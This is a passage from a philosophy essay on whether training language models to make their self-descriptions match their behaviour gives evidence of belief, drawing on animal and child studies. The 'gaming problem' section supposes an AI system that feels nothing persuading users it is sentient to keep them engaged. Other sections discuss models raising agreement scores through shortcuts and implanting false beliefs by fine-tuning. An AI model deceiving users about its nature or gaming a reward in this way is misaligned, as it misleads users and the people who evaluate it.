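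Epstein, Lanza and Skinner thought that the pigeons' trained performance and the chimpanzees' untrained one both came from experience, which nobody had arranged in the chimpanzees' case. Their position is more radical than the view that trained signs are weak evidence, because they did not think the chimpanzees' performance was better evidence of a self-concept than the pigeons'. By 1985 Epstein described such simulations as showing only that an explanation is plausible, so the pigeon experiment showed that a history of reward could produce the behaviour but left open whether it had done so in chimpanzees.

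### How the pigeons did it

Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Gelhard, Wohlman and Thompson tried to train two pigeons to use a mirror and gave up on one of them after nearly a year, whereas one of Epstein's birds had become proficient in 59 minutes. Gallup reported in 1985 that Thompson had failed a second time, despite many telephone conversations with Epstein about the procedure. Epstein cited a successful unpublished replication by Carl Cheney. Uchino and Watanabe (2014), in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited*, trained two pigeons extensively in both habits, using the same movement and reward for each, and both birds combined the habits in the test. The positive evidence comes from fewer than ten birds, but the result is probably real.

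Gallup's main objection was that reinforcing one species until it mimics another does not show that the behaviour arose in the same way in both. That objection would stand even if every replication had worked. Scarf and Colombo (2020) largely accept the objection in *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*. Epstein's experiments recorded whether the birds succeeded but measured little that could reveal how. Scarf and Colombo recommend "signature testing", which compares the errors, biases and limits of two species on the same task.

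They describe two comparisons. In one, four pigeons learned to order pictures containing one, two or three shapes, and researchers then tested them on pairs of larger numbers, from five to nine. The pigeons were right 73.6% of the time, against 74% for two rhesus monkeys in an earlier study. Both species were faster and more accurate when the two numbers were further apart. Both also found eight and nine harder to tell apart than one and two, though both pairs differ by one. Humans show these patterns too. In the other comparison, pigeons learned to distinguish 26 to 58 four-letter words from nonsense. Like baboons and people, they tended to mistake "DNOE" for "DONE".

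The pigeons needed more than a year of training for the first task and at least two years for the second, far more than Epstein's birds had. Scarf and Colombo nevertheless use the results as evidence about how pigeons think. They can do this because rewarding a bird for ordering one, two and three doesn't by itself explain why it would confuse eight with nine. As far as these studies report, nobody has published a comparable analysis of the errors trained pigeons make in front of a mirror, so the mechanism behind the original result is still unresolved.

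Some evidence also suggests that pigeons have part of the ability before training. Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, let eight birds walk to a food bowl beside a mirror, a blank wall or a transparent panel with a strange pigeon behind it. The birds were less active beside the mirror than beside the stranger, and they preened and shook themselves less. They apparently distinguished an animal that moved in time with them from one that did not. Wittek and colleagues still call what trained pigeons do in the mark test "self-recognition-like", because noticing the synchrony is only one step towards working out that the reflection is oneself.

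### Monkeys that went beyond their training

A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained rhesus monkeys to pass the mark test in two ways, and comparing the two is more informative than the pigeon results. In the first experiment, published in 2015, the researchers restrained monkeys in front of a mirror, irritated their faces with a laser and gave them food for touching the irritated spot. After up to 38 days and thousands of trials, the monkeys touched marks on their faces that they could see only in the mirror.

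Anderson and Gallup called the result a "trained simulation" of self-recognition. They compared it to teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, which raises the score without making the person more intelligent. The monkeys also reached for laser spots on the cage wall much as they did for spots on their bodies, as if they had learned only to touch spots. According to Anderson and Gallup, they did not show the spontaneous self-exploration typical of chimpanzees.

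*Nautilus* similarly likens the pigeons to a student who gets a history exam in advance and memorises the sequence of right answers. The comparison suits the monkeys in the 2015 study better, because they had practised touching their own faces in front of a mirror for food. The pigeons had learned two separate skills and did not have to combine them until the test.

*Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a second experiment that rewarded three monkeys for touching a laser spot on a nearby board rather than on their own bodies. The spot was visible only in the mirror, so each monkey had to link a place in the mirror with the felt position of its own hand. After several weeks, the researchers shone the spot on the monkeys' faces, where they had never trained them to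 touch it, and all three touched it. The monkeys then passed the standard mark test in the chair and in their home cages. In the cages they also used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see, which the untrained control monkeys did not do.

According to Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), a commentary under the same title, the trained monkeys continued to touch the spots when the food stopped. In another experiment it describes, a trained and an untrained monkey shared a cage divided by a partition. They interacted socially when the partition was glass, but when it was a mirror, only the trained monkeys showed the touching response. So the trained monkeys had not simply learned to touch themselves whenever they saw a monkey.

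The touches to the face are not decisive, because a monkey that had learned to reach for a spot's real location could extend this skill to its own face without recognising itself. The self-exploration, which Anderson and Gallup had found missing two years earlier, is harder to explain this way, since there was no spot to reach for and no food to earn. *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (Institute of Neuroscience, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017) suggests that monkeys may usually fail the test because they cannot match the mirror image to their felt position, not because they lack a sense of their own bodies. If so, the training taught them a skill that let them show a sense of their bodies they already had.

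Bretas, Taoka and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, studied a single Japanese macaque. For two weeks an experimenter touched her and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a full-length mirror. The researchers never rewarded her for directing an action at her own body, though they gave her a little food to keep her calm. She began to touch laser spots on parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror, and to groom those parts unprompted. Bretas and colleagues consider it debatable whether acquired and spontaneous self-recognition show different levels of self-awareness.

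The contrast with untrained animals is not sharp either. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* reports monkeys that failed the mark test but used mirrors to groom the implants on their heads and to inspect their genitals. It proposes that animals learn such behaviour by noticing that the reflection moves when they do. If so, Gallup's ten days of mirror exposure were also a kind of training, though without food rewards from an experimenter. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, doubted even the evidence from apes, arguing that the experiments were poorly designed and the effects unreliable.

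### How research on metacognition deals with training

Researchers who study metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking) in animals can hardly avoid training them. A monkey cannot say that it is unsure, so researchers give it a task of varying difficulty and a way to skip trials. For example, a monkey might have to judge whether a display contains many dots or few, and mostly skip the borderline displays. It may skip them because it feels unsure, as a person would. But if food or a penalty follows every trial, it could also have learned that borderline displays tend to end in penalties and that skipping avoids them, which would not require access to its own uncertainty.

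*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews controls against this explanation. One is deferred feedback, in which the animal completes several trials before it receives all the rewards and penalties for them together. This makes it hard for the animal to tell which response earned which result, so it can't easily learn a separate lesson about each kind of display.

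Researchers also use transfer as a control, changing the stimuli or the task to see whether the animal still skips the trials it would get wrong. A monkey that had only learned to skip displays with a middling number of dots would have no reason to skip the trials it would fail in a memory test. Subias and colleagues report a consensus, after two decades of such work, that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the results. They also report that most researchers now accept that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, but that the evidence on capuchin monkeys is unclear. Many of these animals had been trained intensively with food rewards.

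Even after researchers rule out the effects of reward, other explanations remain. An animal may skip a trial because none of the answers attracts it much. To test for this, researchers have the animal accept, decline or bet on a trial before the question appears, or bet on its answer after giving it, so that skipping no longer competes with answering. Apes and macaques still expressed confidence and doubt accurately. The animal may also be reacting to anxiety without knowing that it doesn't know the answer, which is harder to rule out from behaviour alone. Since no task rules out every rival explanation, Subias and colleagues recommend testing a species on several tasks with different weaknesses.

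In practice, these researchers treat a history of reward as a rival explanation they have to exclude, not as sufficient reason to discard a result. Even Anderson and Gallup, who are about as strict as anyone in the field, proposed further tests for the monkeys in the 2015 study, which would have been pointless if training had already settled the matter. One was whether the monkeys would go back to treating their reflection as a stranger after some time without a mirror, as untrained macaques do. Another was whether they could find hidden food by watching their own hand in a mirror, as chimpanzees can.

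Anderson and Gallup follow the same rule in their review of gorillas. A male, Mopie, had learned to peel stickers off walls and his own body and exchange them for food. After looking in a mirror, he found and removed a sticker on his head, but when the researchers later used laser spots, he touched one below his chin and ignored one on his head. Anderson and Gallup include this inconsistent result among the mixed evidence on gorillas, and conclude that some individuals may have the capacity. But they ask for strong corroborating evidence before they accept a trained performance, so they give a trained sign less weight at first and more if other evidence supports it.

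### The argument from optimisation

On this view, trained consistency is weak evidence of belief because training could produce it whether or not the model has the relevant belief. Consistency training changes a model's parameters in ways that raise its agreement score. If the model already has a belief about how it handles discriminatory requests, training could raise the score by making its stated rule depend more closely on that belief. If it has no such belief, training could raise the score in other ways, for example by giving it two unconnected habits that happen to fit, or a rule so loose that almost any response complies with it. Someone who saw the higher score would learn that the training had worked, but not much about which of these had happened.

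The argument applies more strongly to Self-CTRL than to the pigeons. Epstein's team rewarded two components and left the birds to combine them, whereas Pres and colleagues rewarded the agreement itself. In that respect their procedure resembles the 2015 laser training. There is also less reason to expect the same mechanism behind the same behaviour in a language model. If a trained rhesus monkey behaves like a chimpanzee, similar brains may be part of the reason, because the two primates share much of their evolutionary history. A language model shares no such history with humans. Anderson and Gallup similarly argue that engineers who program robots to go through the motions of self-recognition in front of a mirror have bypassed the capacity that underlies the behaviour in humans and great apes.

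The argument assumes that training would produce agreement about as easily without a belief as with one. That is plausible where a shortcut is available. Llama could have learned to describe the 40 coins on which Pres and colleagues trained it by memorising 40 numbers unconnected to how it flipped the coins. It could describe its refusals by naming extreme requests that it would have refused anyway, as some of its new rules did. But training doesn't always find a shortcut. The Qwen model's rules became only modestly better at predicting its behaviour, and the long failure to teach one pigeon to use a mirror shows that reward alone can't produce every behaviour. If agreement would be very hard to reach without a common source of information, reaching it would be evidence of such a source, even after training.

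The argument applies only to the agreement that training scored. It gives no reason to expect that a model will describe coins correctly when nobody has scored its descriptions of them. It also leaves open whether trained models have beliefs. A student who saw the exam in advance may know a lot of history, but their exam result is weak evidence that they do.

### The gaming problem

Consistency can also mislead when nobody rewarded it in training, because language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who do have beliefs and feelings. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a similar worry in a 2023 essay on animal sentience for the magazine *Aeon*. In a passage quoted on the LSE website, they say that an AI system that felt nothing might still try to convince its user that it was sentient, meaning that it could feel, because this could serve many of its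 objectives. An obvious example would be a companion app that earns money from long conversations.

Birch returned to the subject in 2025. The worry, now known as the gaming problem, is that a system trained on human behaviour can show the outward signs of a mental state whether or not it has the state. This can happen without any plan to deceive, as long as training favours the signs.

Andrews and Birch were writing about sentience, and their worry may not carry over to belief. Nobody can compare a report of pain with the pain itself, and a system that had learned every outward sign of pain from human text might still feel nothing. Some beliefs are easier to test for. A system that described a coin correctly, bet sensibly on it and changed its estimate after seeing more flips would have to be using information about the coin, however it had learned to do so. On a dispositional account, a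 system that showed the complete pattern of a belief would have the belief. The gaming problem would then be that training might produce the signs researchers look for without the rest of the pattern.

Representationalists have more reason to worry that trained-in consistency is weak evidence, because on their view signs of belief could come from many separate habits instead of one internal state. A model trained on descriptions of people acting on their beliefs has had plenty of material from which to form such habits. Keeling and Street make a similar point when they argue that mimicry is a rival explanation of a model's reports about itself.

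For consistency between self-descriptions and behaviour, though, imitation of human text seems to be a smaller problem than the training reward. If imitation were enough to produce this consistency, models should be fairly consistent about themselves before any special training, but Contreras found that they are not. The reward is therefore the more likely cause when Llama becomes more consistent after Self-CTRL. It has the same role as the objectives in Andrews and Birch's argument, because agreement earns a high score whether or not the model has a corresponding belief.

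### Controls that could restore some of the weight

The argument from optimisation shows that agreement could arise without belief, much as the pigeon experiments showed that a history of reward could produce the chimpanzees' behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out whether it did arise that way in a particular model, and some of the controls used with animals have counterparts for language models.

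Epstein's team covered the mirror to check that the reflection was guiding the pigeons' pecks. The pigeons pecked towards the dot only when they could see the mirror, so the reflection evidently mattered. Pres and colleagues ran a comparable check in behaviour training by hiding Llama's stated rule from the judge that supplied the rewards. Llama's behaviour changed in much the same way as when the judge could see the rule, so there is little reason to think that the rule mattered.

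The held-out coins were a better control, since Llama's statements about them came to match its flips although nobody had scored those statements. This result is closer to that of the monkeys that learned on a board and then touched their own faces than to that of the monkeys that earned food for touching their faces. Llama generalised only from one set of coins to another, but memorising the biases of the trained coins would not have been enough for that.

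Another check, based on signature testing, is to compare the errors in a model's flips and statements. If the same information guides both, a model that flips a coin as heads too often should also overstate that coin's bias towards heads. On the held-out coins, the Self-CTRL model's statements matched its own flips very slightly better than they matched the true biases, while the statements of the model trained on correct answers matched the true biases better than its own flips. This is what we would expect if Self-CTRL tied the statements to the flips, but with ten coins and one training run, the difference could easily be chance. Coins that a model flips at rates far from their true biases would make a better test, because a statement about such a coin cannot match both the flips and the true bias.

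Other controls used with animals are less informative with models. If an animal keeps doing something after the food stops, that is some evidence that it isn't working only for food, since unrewarded habits tend to fade. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, so what it learned can't fade, and its persistence isn't evidence either way. Delaying feedback during the test would also add nothing, because the model isn't learning from feedback then. It would be more informative to change what an action leads to and see whether the model still performs it, as animal researchers do when they make a reward worthless to an animal that has been working for it.

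## The view that trained consistency can be real belief, as in humans

People learn to be consistent partly because other people reward them for it. When a child promises to put the toys away, a parent checks and is pleased or cross depending on the result. Teachers make children justify their answers and resolve contradictions, and friends complain when someone condemns gossip and then gossips. This correction presumably makes adults' words and actions more consistent, but nobody concludes that adults therefore have no beliefs. So the fact that a language model was trained to be consistent can't be enough to show that it has no beliefs.

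This argument is aimed at people who dismiss a model's consistency just because it was trained in. It is compatible with the view that trained consistency is weak evidence of belief. Whether it does more than refute outright dismissal depends on how closely a human upbringing resembles a method like Self-CTRL.

### Learning to be someone with beliefs

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. On the usual view, it works a little like science, in that we watch what someone does and infer the hidden states that caused it. In *Mind-making practices*, Victoria McGeer (2015) argues that folk psychology mainly serves to regulate people. On her account, we learn to think and act in ways that make sense in terms of beliefs and desires, and we press others to do the same.

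She compares this to learning chess. A beginner learns the rules and strategies with a lot of correction from other players, and can then understand what an opponent is trying to do. If the opponent makes a nonsensical move, the player assumes that one of them has made a mistake that needs correcting, rather than trying to work out what other game the opponent might be playing. Similarly, if someone says that a shop is closed and then sets off to buy milk there, we ask them to explain themselves.

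The norms of folk psychology are more complicated than those of chess. According to McGeer, the core norms concern what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do in light of those beliefs and desires. A competent person can bring their words into line with their actions, and their actions into line with their words. Pres and colleagues trained Llama in the same two directions, through explanation training and behaviour training.

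McGeer uses this to explain why we normally take people's word about their own minds. Someone asked "do you really believe that?" usually reconsiders the subject, makes up their mind and then tries to act accordingly. They have the authority of an author, which doesn't require a special ability to observe their own mental states. If their behaviour doesn't match what they said, they should adjust one or the other. On this view, making a self-description true by changing the behaviour it describes isn't suspicious. People do it all the time, and it is part of why their self-descriptions are worth listening to.

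Tadeusz Zawidzki, another philosopher, calls such processes mindshaping in his 2013 book of that name. They include imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, which make a person's dispositions more like those of some model. Zawidzki argues that people can read one another's minds largely because mindshaping has made them similar. Almost any action fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, so someone interpreting a person with a completely different upbringing would have too many possibilities to consider. In *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology*, Fernandez Castro (2017) describes both McGeer and Zawidzki as defenders of a "regulative view".

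Language models are also heavily shaped, first by training to imitate human text and then by training to give answers that people approve of. Zawidzki's account would help explain why we can often predict what these models will do by attributing beliefs to them. But successful prediction would show that the models have beliefs only if belief consists in being predictable in this way, as interpretationists hold.

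Neither philosopher claims that training creates belief from nothing. McGeer accepts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that any creature with flexible behaviour must act more or less rationally to survive. We can therefore explain why a squirrel runs up a tree by saying that it fears the barking dog. But the squirrel complies with the norms of rationality "blindly". Humans start out the same way, but they change because they can put the norms into words, discuss what these require and regulate themselves accordingly.

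This distinction makes it harder to use McGeer's view to argue that Llama has beliefs. During Self-CTRL, an algorithm compared Llama's rule with its response and adjusted Llama's parameters. Llama did not have to notice a contradiction or do anything about it. Afterwards it complied with a norm of consistency more often, but this could be blind compliance, like the squirrel's. McGeer puts most weight on how someone responds to a lapse. In her view, a person who often fails to live up to what they say can still be competent if they are disposed to accept correction and adjust. To apply her standard to a model, researchers would have to point out a mismatch between its words and its behaviour, then see whether it revised the right one and acted on the revision. Pres and colleagues instead measured how often mismatches occurred.

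### Teaching children to do what they say

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments on children that closely resemble consistency training. A child says what they will do or have done, and an adult rewards them if their words match their actions. The psychologists call this match "correspondence".

In the earliest of the well-known studies, *Developing correspondence between the non-verbal and verbal behavior of preschool children* (1968), Risley and Hart worked with two groups of six children. At first, they gave each child a snack at the end of the day for reporting that they had used a particular preschool material during free play, whether or not this was true. These rewards had little effect on what the children played with. The researchers then gave the snack only for true reports, and the children in one group began to use the material. After the researchers had repeated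 both steps with several other materials, rewarding a report without checking it was enough to get these children to use the material the next day. As Risley and Hart put it, "saying" controlled "doing" 22 or more hours later.

In the other group, children rewarded for true reports at first used the material no more than before, but claimed to have used it less often, until their reports matched their play. Children can earn a reward for agreement by changing either their reports or their play, so one group received something like behaviour training and the other something like explanation training. The second group also came to change their play, but only after the researchers found ways to keep them reporting.

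In *Correspondence between saying and doing*, Rogers-Warren and Baer (1976) used a similar method to teach five small groups of preschool children to share and to praise each other. Adults demonstrated the behaviour and rewarded reports of it. When they rewarded any report, true or not, the children reported more sharing and praising. When they rewarded only true reports, the children also shared and praised more.

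These results show that the training works, but they give less evidence about whether children also match their actions to their words in new kinds of action. *Generalization of Say-Do Correspondence* (Luciano, Herruzo and Barnes-Holmes, 2001) tested this with children of about four and five. The researchers first checked that the children understood what it means to do what one says. An adult said she would close her eyes, then either closed them or touched her nose, and asked whether she had done what she said. Twenty children answered five such questions correctly. The researchers dropped those whose actions already matched their words without training, which left 11.

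These 11 children learned to say which of three identical figures on a panel they would touch, then go to another room and touch it. If they did, they got a token to exchange for a prize. The experimenter also told each child that they were a big boy or girl because they did what they said, asked why they were big, and corrected the answer until the child gave the full reason. The children took 14 to 51 attempts to reach the required run of matches. The two youngest succeeded only after the researchers began taking away all their tokens for a mismatch.

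The researchers then gradually reduced the rewards. During this stage, five children kept announcing their choice aloud, while the other six learned to announce it by moving a sticker on a piece of paper near the panel. All 11 then faced three new tasks, announcing their choices either aloud or with stickers and picture cards. Only the first attempt at each task was a clean test, because the researchers rewarded the first match. The table shows how many children matched on that attempt.

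| New task | Announced aloud (5 children) | Used stickers or cards (6 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pencil on one of three shelves | 1 | 5 |
| Pick up one of three objects | 2 | 5 |
| Go to one of two doors | 1 | 4 |

A child who did each task but chose at random would match a third of the time on the shelves and objects and half the time on the doors. At that rate, the children who spoke would have made about six matches in 15 attempts, and they made four. The children with stickers and cards would have made seven in 18, and they made 14. So the children who spoke showed no sign of carrying the agreement over on their first attempt, while most of the others did. The three children who matched on all three tasks had all used stickers and cards.

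Luciano and colleagues suggest that the cards worked as reminders. Most of the children took the card with them in their pocket, though those who did were no more likely to succeed. All the children learned the new tasks quickly once they were rewarded, and none made more than two errors after the first attempt. The training had evidently prepared them to match their words and deeds in new situations, even when they didn't do so immediately.

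Pino, Herruzo and Herruzo (2019), in *A New Intervention Procedure for Improving Classroom Behavior of Neglected Children*, applied the method to five neglected kindergarten children who spent much more of their lessons out of their seats, distracted or disrupting others than five classmates did. Outside the classroom, the researchers rewarded each child for touching the picture they had said they would touch, until the child also kept their word about two other simple acts. This took two days. Then the teacher asked the children before each activity how they would behave, and afterwards rewarded them if they had behaved that way. Their disruptive behaviour quickly fell to the level of their classmates. But the study had no group of neglected children whom the teacher rewarded for good behaviour without the earlier training, so the improvement may owe little to anything the children had learned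 about keeping their word.

### Did the children learn a rule?

Children may come to do what they say without learning a rule about keeping their word. A child who gets a snack only for truthfully reporting that they shared must share to get it. The snack thus rewards the sharing too, and what the child says may have no effect on whether they share. Rogers-Warren and Baer raised this possibility themselves.

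In *Correspondence training*, Deacon and Konarski (1987) compared two ways of training 12 adults with intellectual disabilities. They rewarded six for doing what they had said they would do, and the other six for the same actions when they had said nothing beforehand. The two groups behaved much alike during the training, and four people in each appeared to develop a general tendency to do what they said they would. This is surprising in the second group, because nobody had rewarded them for matching their actions to their words. Deacon and Konarski think the participants were probably following rules, meaning descriptions of what would earn a reward, and that these rules did not depend on announcing an action first. With only six people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

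Baer, Detrich and Weninger (1988), in *On the functional role of the verbalization in correspondence training procedures*, tested whether a child's own statement about what they will do affects what they then do. Six children in a day-care centre received rewards for playing with certain toys. Before they played, an adult prompted them, and the researchers varied whether the child then said what they would do. Whether the child spoke made no difference to how much they played with the toys. The children played with them much less when neither the adult nor the child said anything beforehand, so the adult's prompt was enough to increase play. Baer and colleagues doubt many psychologists' assumption that this kind of training teaches children to regulate themselves.

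Training Llama's behaviour gave a similar result when Pres and colleagues hid the model's stated rule from the judge. In both cases, the system may have learned what behaviour the trainer wanted with little influence from its own statement.

Luciano and colleagues' experiment also counts against a simple version of the rule explanation. All 11 children had to explain that they were big because they had done what they said. If learning to state the rule had been enough, the children who announced their choices aloud should have done about as well on the new tasks as those with cards. The children who announced their choices may have learned the rule but forgotten what they chose on the way to the other room, as four-year-olds might well do.

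Psychologists never settled the dispute. They used the term "correspondence training" for various procedures, and Paniagua (1990), in *A procedural analysis of correspondence training techniques*, counted five ways of rewarding correspondence alone. According to Lloyd (2002), in *A review of correspondence training*, researchers almost abandoned the subject after 1992. Some have since returned to it, but Rodríguez Pérez (2025), in *La regulación verbal del comportamiento*, finds that there is still no consensus about how verbal behaviour relates to other behaviour. She rejects the idea that a person first forms a rule and then applies it in other situations. She traces the assumption that speech controls action to the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, and contrasts it with the view of his colleague Lev Vygotsky, who saw speech and action as parts of a single problem-solving process.

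The psychologists disagreed about what the training had taught, but not about whether the children had beliefs. Even a child who had learned only to touch whichever figure earned a token presumably believed that there was a panel in the next room. This supports the argument from human upbringing, since rewarding the children for consistency didn't make anyone doubt that they had beliefs. But their consistency contributed little to that judgement, because before the training the same 11 children had failed to do what they said, and nobody doubted that they had beliefs then either.

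### How training can give a state its content

The argument so far has been that training doesn't count against a claim of belief. According to a family of theories called teleosemantics, a history of training can also count in favor of one. These theories are meant to explain how a state inside an animal or machine can be about something, and how it can be wrong. The proposed explanation is based on the state's function, which is understood in terms of its history. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive, and this is still its function when it fails to do so.

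Fred Dretske applied this idea to learning. One of his examples is a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and then avoids butterflies that look like monarchs. The bird already had an internal state that occurred when it saw that wing pattern. After the bad meal, this state began to help control the bird's behaviour because of what it indicated. Dretske argued that the state thereby became a representation that helps explain the behaviour. If the bird avoids a harmless viceroy, which looks much like a monarch, its learning history explains the mistake.

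Dretske contrasted such animals with simple machines. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and switches on the heating, but an engineer put it there because it indicates temperature. The thermostat didn't learn to use it. By this distinction, a trained language model resembles the bird more than the thermostat. Nobody wrote Llama's internal states by hand. Training strengthened whichever ones led to rewarded outputs, much as the bad meal changed the role of the bird's internal states. This weakens the comparison with robots programmed to go through the motions of self-recognition, though someone could object that an algorithm run by researchers isn't the model's own learning in the way that the bird's learning is its own.

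Ruth Millikan placed more emphasis on the systems that use a representation. A honeybee's dance represents where nectar is because other bees use the dance to find nectar, and they succeed in the normal way only if the nectar is there. Nicholas Shea combined ideas of both kinds in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He asked which internal relations explain how a system performs the functions that natural selection or learning has stabilised. On his account, learning from feedback is one process that can give a system the functions needed for representation.

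Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a related condition to language models. Researchers have found that some models' activation patterns for colour words mirror, to a modest degree, the similarities between the colours. Williams argues that this alone doesn't show that the models represent colours, because with enough ingenuity one can find such mirroring almost anywhere. For this to count as representation, the model has to use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. He illustrates what that could look like with cells in the rat hippocampus that respond to particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and some models of how rats plan a route suggest that their brains use this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

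He also warns that a correspondence with one thing can be a by-product of a correspondence with another. For example, a model might track how people use colour words, and so mirror the colours themselves only indirectly. Teleosemantics has a similar difficulty in determining exactly what a state represents. A frog snaps at any small dark moving object, including flies, and philosophers disagree about whether its visual state represents flies or small dark moving objects.

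The difficulty matters for Self-CTRL because the reward could strengthen states with different kinds of content. In the coin experiment, a stated bias earned the highest reward when it equalled the share of heads in Llama's flips. If training strengthened a state because it carried information about those flips, a teleosemanticist has some reason to say that the state represents them. In the refusal experiment, a jury of copies of Llama gave the reward. Training could have strengthened states that tracked how Llama treats discriminatory requests, or states that tracked which rules the jury would accept. A rule about hacking credit cards, given in answer to a question about AI and human control, looks more like a result of tracking what the jury would accept.

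Teleosemantics is a theory of content, and desires and intentions have content, just as beliefs do. Behaviour training might give a model a state that works like an instruction to refuse certain requests, without giving it a belief that it refuses them. To count as a belief, the state would also have to meet a condition like the one Hofweber and colleagues give, that it persists because it contributes to truthful answers.

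Making content depend on history also faces a well-known objection. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk and act as he did, but on most versions of teleosemantics its states would initially be about nothing because they have no history, which many people find hard to believe. Dispositionalists would credit the copy with beliefs from the start, so they can't use teleosemantics to argue that training helps.

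### Where the analogy is weaker

Children plausibly have beliefs long before anyone teaches them to keep their word. Luciano and colleagues selected children who could already tell whether an adult had done what she said. In De Freitas Ribeiro's *Correspondence in children's self-report*, eight children aged three to five reported quite accurately which toys they had played with before any rewards were given. Some began to claim they had played with all six toys, but only after the researcher had rewarded them for reporting play. On this objection, training gives children better control over how they express and act on beliefs they already have, whereas a model may have no beliefs before the training.

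One reply is that Self-CTRL didn't start from nothing either, since Llama had already learned a great deal from pretraining and fine-tuning. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models, at least, are already fairly consistent about the world. Such models may have beliefs about the world, and consistency training may extend those beliefs to the models' own behaviour. But anyone making this reply has to show that the earlier states were beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues deny that pretraining alone can produce beliefs, and the analogy with children can't settle the question because it assumes that the learner has beliefs from the start.

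Human training also covers far more of life than Llama's training on refusals did. A child has to keep promises about toys, bedtime and secrets to parents, friends and teachers, who notice different failures. The child could perhaps satisfy one of these people with a separate habit for each situation, but to satisfy all of them over many years, it is much easier to keep track of what one has said and act on it. A few narrow habits might have been enough for Llama, so its consistency is weaker evidence of belief. The difference is one of degree, and researchers could reduce it by training models on many more kinds of statement and action.

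The people who correct children have beliefs and can explain why a contradiction matters, whereas Llama's jurors only judged whether a response complied with a rule. Human correction also never stops, according to McGeer, and it goes both ways, because people who are corrected can dispute the norm. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. But this difference probably bears more on whether a model is a full participant in folk psychology than on whether it has any beliefs. A person stranded alone on an island would still believe that the tide was coming in. Children also learn from books, which have no beliefs, so the trainer's beliefs seem to matter only through their effect on the quality of the correction.

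The difference that most weakens the analogy with humans is that we have grounds other than trained consistency for attributing beliefs to people. Each of us knows from our own experience that we have beliefs, and other people have similar brains and share our evolutionary history. Infants look for hidden objects before they can talk about them. We are therefore almost certain that a child has beliefs before we consider the child's trained consistency, which hardly changes our confidence.

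Suppose trained consistency is 1.1 times as likely in a system with the relevant belief as in one without it. If we start out 99% confident that a child has the belief, the evidence raises our confidence to slightly over 99%, and if we start out 10% confident that a model has it, the evidence raises our confidence to about 11%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so nearly all of the difference between the conclusions comes from the starting confidence. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any ratio close to one.

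Defenders of the analogy can reply that independent grounds for attributing belief needn't be biological. An interpretationist would accept a broad pattern of sensible behaviour, and a representationalist might accept what researchers find inside the model. Both replies are reasonable, but on either one the case for belief has to come from something other than the analogy. The human example shows that a system can be trained to act consistently with a belief and still have that belief. This refutes the claim that training automatically disqualifies a model, but it isn't evidence that Llama, or any other model, has the belief in question.

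## The view that it depends on what the training changed

A third view is that trained consistency can be good or poor evidence of belief, depending on what the training changed. Two models can score the same for agreement even if one has only learned to give matching answers and the other draws on a belief both when it speaks and when it acts. Proponents of this view therefore look for tests that would distinguish the two models.

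### Three things training might install

Suppose researchers train a model until it says a certain coin has a 70% chance of heads and also writes heads in about 70% of its simulated flips. The model may have memorised "0.7" as the answer to a question about the coin and separately learned to write heads about seven times in ten, without either response influencing the other.

The model may instead have learned a broad policy of sounding and acting consistent. It might describe any coin it is unsure of as fair and flip it about evenly. For user requests, it might state vague rules and respond cautiously, so that a judge seldom finds a conflict between the two. Pres and colleagues had to design Self-CTRL to avoid the all-purpose rule "be safe", which looks like part of such a policy.

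Or the model may have one belief-like state that registers the coin's bias and drives both the statement and the flips. These possibilities make different predictions:

| What the training installed | In an untrained domain | When researchers alter internal activations | When the evidence or the goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate matching responses | Agreement is no better than before training | Altering the source of the statement leaves the action alone, and the reverse | Statement and action come apart |
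| A policy of consistency | Agreement carries over where a vague or cautious answer is enough | Altering the policy affects agreement on every subject at once | Statement and action stay compatible, but may not follow the evidence |
| One belief-like state | Agreement carries over wherever the state is relevant | Altering the state shifts statement and action together | New evidence changes both, while a new goal changes only the action |

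The last column separates evidence from goals because a belief leads to different actions when combined with different goals. If the model has a belief-like state, telling it that someone has swapped the coin for one that favours tails should change both the bias it states and the flips it produces. If we instead ask it to bet on the less likely side of the original coin, it should pick tails and still state 70% heads. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that accurate beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, but the two would produce very different text.

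Experiments with implanted facts show that similar behaviour can have different sources. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.3-70B believe false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried giving the model persuasive instructions before the conversation, directly editing some of its parameters, and fine-tuning it on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true. Direct editing worked poorly. The instructed and fine-tuned models both applied the implanted claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the claims over four turns, the instructed models often gave them up, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept them.

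Fine-tuning also had limits. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A real model can have part of the pattern we expect of a belief and lack the rest. None of these methods rewarded agreement between words and actions, so the study doesn't show what consistency training changes in a model.

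### An example with numbers

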